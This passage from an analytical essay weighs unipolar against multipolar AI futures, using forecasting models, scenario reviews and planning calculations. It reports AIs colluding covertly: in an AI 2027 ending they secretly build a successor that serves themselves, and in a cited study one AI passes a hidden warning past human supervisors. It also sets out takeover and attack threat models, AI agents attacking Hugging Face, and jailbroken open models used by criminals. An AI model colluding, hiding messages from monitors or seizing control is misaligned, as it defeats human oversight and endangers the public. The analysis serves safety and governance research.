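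A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of a unipolar outcome would be 20% if nobody expected one, and every ten percentage points of expectation add five points to the actual chance. Expectations then match the actual chance at 40%, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. If every ten points of expectation instead subtract five, because followers race harder, the two match at about 13%. In the first case, an announced forecast of 40% would be accurate, but 20 of those 40 points would exist only because people believed it.

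### What surveys ask

No forecast of polarity is as well known as the many forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance on a fairly closely related question. They approached 135 people and received 75 replies, half as many as the experiment above would need. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

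One scenario was clearly unipolar, with a single hostile AI quickly becoming capable of dominating the world. Others involved war, deliberate misuse, or a gradual loss of control to many systems. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Their answers can't give the overall chance of a unipolar outcome, because they leave out every future without a catastrophe and because a war could end with one power in charge or several.

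Four years later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still noted that data was lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It reports that many AI experts know little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least informed also tend to be the least worried. A poll of AI experts about polarity might therefore partly measure which of them had already heard of the idea of a singleton.

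A direct question would also need to specify a date. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Someone could agree and still expect a long period with many superintelligent systems first, during which the world slowly gets better at coordinating until it acts as one. That person would answer "multipolar" for 2040 and "unipolar" for the distant future.

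Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can also understate the chance of a unipolar outcome, because whoever ruled a unipolar world could decide whether bets paid out and what money was worth. Suppose traders think a unipolar outcome has a 40% chance but expect a dollar to be worth only half as much to them if it happens. They will pay only 25 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the outcome is unipolar, since 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25. An observer who read the price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 15 percentage points.

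### What scenario writers assume

Many people get their picture of the future from detailed scenarios, in which the assumptions largely determine whether the outcome is unipolar or multipolar. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its American competitors by three to nine months, while a Chinese developer, DeepCent, is eventually only about two months behind. But OpenBrain's AI eventually speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of about 50, so those two months equal more than eight years of progress at the ordinary pace.

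The story has two endings. In one, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor that serves the two AIs rather than humanity. In the other, the US government gives OpenBrain the use of other US companies' computing power, and a small committee controls the resulting AI. The race starts out close, but neither ending leaves several strong companies competing.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, offer five scenarios without predicting which will happen. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the best systems is. In "The Plateau", developers run short of good data and investors lose interest, so small, cheap models spread everywhere. In "Big AI", progress depends on computing power, and only a few firms can afford enough of it.

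| Scenario | Main assumption | Where power ends up |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI greatly accelerates AI research, and the leading AI is misaligned | One AI, built jointly by two rivals |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The US government pools computing power in time to build a safer AI | Mainly a small American committee |
| "The Plateau" | More data and computing power stop helping much | Many developers and users |
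| "Big AI" | Training costs billions, and governments and investors turn against open models | A handful of American companies |

Diffusion sometimes causes harm in these stories. In one ending of "The Plateau", an open-weight developer matches the leader's breakthrough within four months and releases its model with safeguards against misuse. Researchers soon break the safeguards, and criminals use the model to attack businesses and local governments around the world. Expectations can also ease a race in "The Plateau", where talk of an arms race fades once policymakers decide that AI won't give anyone a decisive military edge.

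Detail can make a scenario more convincing than it should be. Each added event makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all of them hold is 17%. But several different stories might end with a single winner, so a low probability for *AI 2027* wouldn't imply a low probability for unipolar outcomes in general.

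### How opinion moved as OpenAI's lead shrank

For years, most writing about superintelligence assumed a fast takeoff and a single winner. This view was appealing partly because it implied a plan, which was to work out how to align the first superintelligence and make sure that a careful project built it. Multipolar futures are more varied and harder to summarise, and some people who came to expect slower progress and several powers were much less sure what to work on. The singleton view may therefore have stayed popular partly because it was easier to act on, regardless of how likely it seemed.

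The view also fit the period when OpenAI appeared to be years ahead of everyone else, although its measured lead was only about a year. As Anthropic, Google and others caught up, more writers began to argue for or assume a world of many AIs. This account is based on published work, which may not reflect what most researchers thought.

Arguments that a multipolar world would be better also became more common. People may have been rationalising an outcome that had come to seem more likely. But they had also seen a few companies gain a great deal of influence, which is a good reason to worry more about concentrated power. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

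The change in forecasts is easier to assess, because the singleton view also predicts a close race. Someone who has moved from a 30% to a 60% chance of a multipolar outcome solely because the race is close must think a close race is 3.5 times as likely if the world is heading for a multipolar outcome as it is if the world is heading for a singleton. If those likelihoods are 90% and 80%, as in the earlier example, the estimate should have risen only to about 33%.

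## When a multipolar outcome is likely enough to plan for

Even a 33% chance of a multipolar outcome may be more than enough to justify planning for one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* asks whether multipolar scenarios are too unrealistic to bother with. The answer depends on what else planners could do with the same effort, so no fixed percentage can settle it.

### The break-even probability

The value of planning for an outcome is the outcome's probability multiplied by how much planning would help if it happened. Suppose one unit of effort could raise the chance of a good future by 5 percentage points in a multipolar world, or by 1 point in a unipolar one. (These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters.) If p is the chance of a multipolar outcome, multipolar work is worth 5p and unipolar work is worth 1 − p. Multipolar work is therefore the better use of effort when p is above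 one in six, or about 17%.

In general, if multipolar work brings an improvement of a and unipolar work brings b, the break-even probability is b / (a + b).

| Improvement from multipolar work | Improvement from unipolar work | Break-even chance of a multipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 point | 17% |
| 2 points | 1 point | 33% |
| 1 point | 1 point | 50% |
| 1 point | 2 points | 67% |
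| 1 point | 5 points | 83% |

So a multipolar outcome can be worth planning for even if its probability is 50% or less, provided the same effort would do less good in a unipolar world.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses this method to compare early and late dates for AGI. It calls the improvement "leverage" and separates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from how good the future would be without one. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI fully automated AI research by 2035 than by 2027. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

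Forethought's figures are about timing, but the same distinction applies to polarity. Suppose multipolar work reduces the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but a surviving multipolar world is worth only 40% as much as a surviving unipolar one because its powers waste resources guarding against each other. The 5-point reduction is then worth only as much as a 2-point reduction in a unipolar world, and the break-even probability rises from 17% to 33%.

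The break-even probability also differs from person to person. Forethought suggests that researchers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines, while funders may do more good on medium ones. Similarly, a diplomat who negotiates arms treaties may do five times as much good in a multipolar world as in a unipolar one, while the reverse may be true for a safety researcher at the leading company.

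Returns also diminish as more people work on the same thing. Suppose each doubling of effort adds the same improvement, and that this improvement is again five times as large for multipolar work. The best share of effort for multipolar work is then 5p / (5p + 1 − p), where p is the chance of a multipolar outcome. That share is half at the 17% break-even point, 71% when p is 33%, and still about a fifth when p is only 5%. A community of planners should therefore usually divide its effort between the two outcomes instead of putting it all into the more likely one.

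Multipolar scenarios have received less attention, so some easy improvements may remain. But the reason may be that people don't know what to do about them, in which case an improvement of 5 points is too optimistic.

### A multipolar period that ends with one winner

Some worlds that end up unipolar will be multipolar for years first. Planners who ask only about the final outcome can easily miss these worlds. In the example below, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that one power will eventually win.

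| Scenario | Probability | Gain from multipolar work | Gain from unipolar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner from the start | 60% | 0 | 1 point |
| Several powers first, one winner later | 30% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Several powers indefinitely | 10% | 5 points | 0 |

Multipolar work is worth 1.4 points on average (0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5), compared with 0.9 for unipolar work. If this person ignored the multipolar period and counted only lasting multipolar outcomes, multipolar work would seem to be worth 0.5 points, less than unipolar work.

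Preventing war is one way to do good during such a period. If the period lasts 20 years and the chance of a catastrophic war is 1% a year, the total risk is 18%. Halving the annual risk would reduce the total to just under 10%, even if one power took over in year 21. Forethought thinks the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high annual risk, which could fall once one country dominates or several agree on a stable division of power.

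The multipolar period may also determine who eventually wins and what limits the winner accepts. *Timelines to what*, an essay on career planning, recommends thinking about when the important decisions will be made instead of treating one expected date as a deadline. By that standard, a short multipolar period in which governments write the rules for AI could matter more than a long one in which little changes.

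### Preparing for an outcome or promoting it

This section is about preparing for a multipolar outcome, which is different from trying to bring one about. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 60% in a multipolar world and 50% in a unipolar one. A project that makes a multipolar outcome 2 percentage points more likely raises the overall chance of survival by 0.2 points. If a multipolar outcome has a 20% chance of happening, preparation that raises the chance of survival in that world by 5 points raises the overall chance by 1 point, or five times as much.

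Promoting an outcome also does harm if it turns out to be the worse one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that anyone who thinks unipolar outcomes are safer can reverse their recommendations. For example, they recommend limiting the resources available to AGIs, which someone who wanted a unipolar outcome would oppose. Such limits can help the defender. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the defender starts 51 days late, the attacker wins by a day. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days and the defender is ready after 126.

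### Eight factors to watch

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists eight factors that could affect the odds of a multipolar outcome, and describes the list as highly speculative. It poses the factors as questions, with considerations on both sides. The table restates them as things people can observe, using the quantities from the models of conflict and growth.

| Factor | What it changes | What to observe | Raises the odds of a multipolar outcome | Lowers them |
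|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | Lag, and the risk of attack | Export controls, nationalisation, tension over Taiwan | China makes enough advanced chips of its own | A government merges its developers and cuts off foreign rivals |
| Developers' positions | Diffusion | What the leading companies publish, sell and withhold | They license or release strong models | They keep their best models for internal use |
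| Open models | Diffusion and lag | The capability gap between open and closed models | The gap shrinks | The gap grows |
| Compute | Lag and feedback | Who owns the chips, and how many a strong model needs | Efficient models let small developers compete | One developer buys most of the new chips |
| Research automation | Feedback | How much faster research gets at each developer | Every developer speeds up about equally | Only the leader speeds up, and keeps accelerating |
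| Agent economies | Defence and feedback | Who controls the AI agents that do business | Many owners can refuse deals and protect themselves | One company's agents take most of the trade |
| Brain emulation | Lag | Progress on emulating animal brains, and its cost | Many groups can afford different emulations | One group runs millions of copies of a few minds |
| Historical cycles | Diffusion | Whether specialised or general systems win customers | Specialists take business from the largest systems | Larger systems keep getting cheaper to run per task |

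Research automation probably deserves the most weight, because strong enough feedback can outweigh all the other factors in the table. Developers' positions deserve much less weight. The essay contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's support for open models with Dario Amodei's support for regulation, but executives can change their minds when their companies' interests change.

Geopolitics can make a multipolar outcome both more and less likely. Export controls lengthen China's lag now but give it more reason to build its own chip industry. The essay cites a projected 30% chance that China will invade Taiwan by 2030, and raises the possibility that an obvious American lead in AI might provoke a war. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that if current trends continue, the AI race may become multipolar and more fragmented as more countries build competitive AI industries, though it acknowledges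 that the United States and China remain firmly ahead. A country with a successful AI industry isn't necessarily a pole, since a stronger power might still be able to overrule it.

Brain emulation is the least likely of the eight to matter soon. Researchers have only recently mapped a fruit fly's brain, and a detailed copy of a human one may be decades away. A less demanding approach records an animal's behaviour and brain activity and trains a model to predict them, so far with mice. Even if emulation worked for humans, emulated minds could be as easy to copy as other software, so the result might be either a diverse population or an enormous workforce with a single owner.

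The historical cycle is hard to use for prediction. According to the essay, systems often start decentralised, centralise because large organisations are cheaper to run, and then decentralise again as specialists find advantages. That pattern doesn't show how long each stage lasts, and one power could make its dominance permanent during the centralised stage.

An indicator matters to a planner only if it could change the plan. Suppose someone puts the chance of a multipolar outcome at 40% and the break-even probability is 17%. This person should switch to unipolar work only if new evidence is more than 3.3 times as likely in a world heading for a unipolar outcome as in one heading for a multipolar outcome. Solid evidence that one company's research was accelerating far faster than everyone else's might be that informative, but a developer's change of policy on open models probably isn't.

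### Services instead of agents

People have proposed several ways to make a multipolar world safe. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on LessWrong, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service might translate a contract or design a protein and then stop, whereas an agent pursues open-ended goals indefinitely.

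Together, these services could do anything a superintelligence could. Creating a new service is itself a task, so other services can do it, and AI research can speed up without anyone building a general agent that improves itself. Some scientific tools already resemble this. In Stanford's "Virtual Lab", one AI coordinates several others that use specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

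The main objection is that people want agents. Someone with a well-defined task can buy a service, but someone who just wants more money would prefer an AI that finds its own ways to earn it with little supervision. Companies already sell agents, and competition rewards agents that need less human help. Giving AIs bounded tasks may not limit what they do, either. Each of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had its own task and was supposed to work alone.

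Four years later, Drexler revisited his proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought his abstract model of AI development fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. But even if he is right about how AI develops, one company could own all the important services. The proposal does much more to reduce the danger of a single AI taking over than to reduce the danger of a single owner.

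### AIs that are better at cooperating

Cooperative AI researchers try to give AI systems the skills to find and keep agreements, for instance when the systems act for different people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes three obstacles to good deals: finding a partner, negotiating terms and enforcing them. A personal AI could search constantly for partners and negotiate with their AIs. In Critch's story, company boards fail to agree on restraint because none wants to go first. Their AIs might draft an agreement that takes effect only once everyone has joined.

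AIs could also enforce agreements in ways that humans can't. Suppose two AIs each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they meet only once and can't see each other's plans, each does better by betraying. Now suppose each can read the other's code, and each is programmed to cooperate only if it can verify that the other will. An AI that betrays then gets 1 instead of 3, so each does better by cooperating. According to the essay, Critch and colleagues have explored designs of this kind.

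Such designs are needed even if AIs have good intentions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that intelligent AIs with the right values can still end up in game-theoretic tragedies, where each makes a sensible choice and everyone loses. In his example, one self-driving car works out that tailgating another would make the other car's passenger pull over, and then threatens to tailgate.

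The chief objection is that the same skills would help AIs cooperate against people or make credible threats. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had negative inside information about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Another AI understood the hidden warning and changed its advice. Human supervisors could have read every word without noticing anything wrong. Researchers therefore need ways to encourage cooperation that benefits outsiders too, because being better at reaching agreements doesn't ensure that.

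### A constitution for many kinds of minds

In *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of their book *Gaming the Future* (updated version summarised in Duettmann 2024), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson doubt that anyone can write down the right goals for a superintelligence. They would rather extend to AIs the institutions that already let people with different goals cooperate voluntarily, such as property, contracts and courts. A voluntary deal usually benefits everyone who agrees to it, so the participants don't need to share values.

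Their proposal is modeled on the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another. It was designed more to avoid tyranny than to produce the best government. Similarly, many AIs with limited powers would watch one another, and each would have reason to defend the rules because it would depend on the others.

The book also recommends technology that lets organisations work together without merging. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. One company could train its AI on another's medical records without seeing the records or revealing the AI. Inspectors could use similar methods to check that a model meets a safety standard without learning how it works. These techniques still require too much computation for large AI systems.

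*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, calls it very optimistic about how cooperative AIs will be. Constitutional checks work among humans partly because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. *Welcome New Players* itself adds that much of civilisation's stability comes from people's limited ability to fake their motives, a limit AIs may not share. An AI would have little reason to uphold the rules once it was strong enough not to need the others.

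Voluntary rules can't stop someone who prefers to build a weapon, so the authors propose physical enforcement against the most dangerous technologies. In *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter, they admit that this departs from the decentralised evolution they otherwise favour. They want many parties to monitor one another instead of one authority monitoring everyone. But if no participant can resist the enforcement, those parties together form a single pole, and the proposal may be a plan for a well-designed singleton.

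### Technology that favours defence

Another approach is to make attacks fail regardless of who launches them. Duettmann connects her book to "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, a movement associated with Vitalik Buterin that favours speeding up protective technologies. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider two ways an AI might take over: it might spread gradually through the economy before striking, or it might exploit existing weaknesses in a sudden attack before its developer has released it. They propose better protection for computers, public health and infrastructure, as well as tools that help people make decisions and monitoring of AI systems.

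Some of this technology exists. An operating system core called seL4 gives each part of a program access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest. Mathematicians have proved that this separation works, and vehicles that used seL4 withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also suggests requiring the US National Security Agency to tell American companies about the security flaws it has found or bought.

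The most serious objection, which Otto and SammyDMartin raise themselves, is that defensive AI has to stay within the law while an attacker doesn't. For example, a defender can't simply install security updates on other people's computers, even if a hostile AI is about to take them over.

*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* is more hopeful, arguing that the world already favours defence and that bioweapons are hard to make. These points are somewhat reassuring about human attackers, but much less so about a superintelligence, which might find attacks that no one has thought of. Deterrence also assumes that the victims survive an attack and can identify and punish whoever launched it.

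### Actions that help either way

Some work is valuable whether or not one power wins. Probably the best example is reducing the extra time and computing power that alignment requires. If safety adds only 1% to training time, a careful leader can take the necessary measures without losing its lead, and most competitors in a multipolar world might adopt them voluntarily. But if safety requires a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of testing, only a developer far ahead of its rivals could accept those requirements.

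Checking AI systems for hidden loyalties would also help, since an insider could use such loyalties to seize power in any country. Protecting people from engineered diseases would help as well. Outside inspections of AI developers could warn governments that one company is getting far ahead of the others, or confirm that several have slowed down. The inspectors would have to keep exact capabilities secret to avoid encouraging a first strike.

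International cooperation probably belongs in this group too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising", a game in which players act out possible AI futures. It reports that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that players found it hard to reconcile corporate and national interests. This is weak evidence about real governments, because it consists of patterns the game's facilitators noticed, and the game's rules may have encouraged some of them.

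Work that helps in both multipolar and unipolar worlds can be the best choice even if it isn't the most effective in either. For example, work that brings 2 points in either world beats work that brings 5 points only in a multipolar world if the chance of a multipolar outcome is below 40%.

### Actions that trade one outcome against the other

Other actions help in one world at the expense of the other.

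| Action | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge AI projects | Less racing among the merged projects | Fewer independent checks on whoever controls the result |
| Help followers catch up | More time for them to complete a defence | The leader has less time to be careful |
| Release strong open-weight models | Many people can study the models and use them for defence | Criminals and hostile states get them too |
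| Harden AI data centres against attack | A hostile AI can't easily disable its rivals | An aligned AI can't easily disable dangerous ones |

Hardening data centres against a misaligned AI also stops an aligned one from removing dangerous rivals. Suppose that the first AI takes over without these defences, and that several AIs survive with them. If the first AI has a 10% chance of being aligned and humanity has a 40% chance of surviving among several AIs, the defences are worthwhile. If these chances are 90% and 70%, the defences make things worse. The case for protecting every AI from the others therefore weakens as the first AI becomes more likely to be aligned.

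Protecting people doesn't involve the same trade-off. An aligned AI could disable a rival's computers without releasing a pathogen, so air filters and vaccines would hardly hinder it. Planners who disagree about which outcome is better could still agree to start by protecting people.

The break-even probability is also higher if work aimed at a multipolar world does harm in a unipolar one. Suppose releasing open-weight models gained 5 points in a multipolar world but lost 2 points in a unipolar one. The chance of a multipolar outcome would have to be above 37.5% for the release to be better than work that gains 1 point in a unipolar world, compared with 17% if the release did no harm. Below about 29%, releasing the models would be worse than doing nothing.

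Timing also matters because some of these choices are much harder to undo than others. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but a developer that delays a release can still publish the model a year later, when the indicators may be clearer. A merger falls between the two, since a government could undo it only while the government was still more powerful than the people running the merged project.
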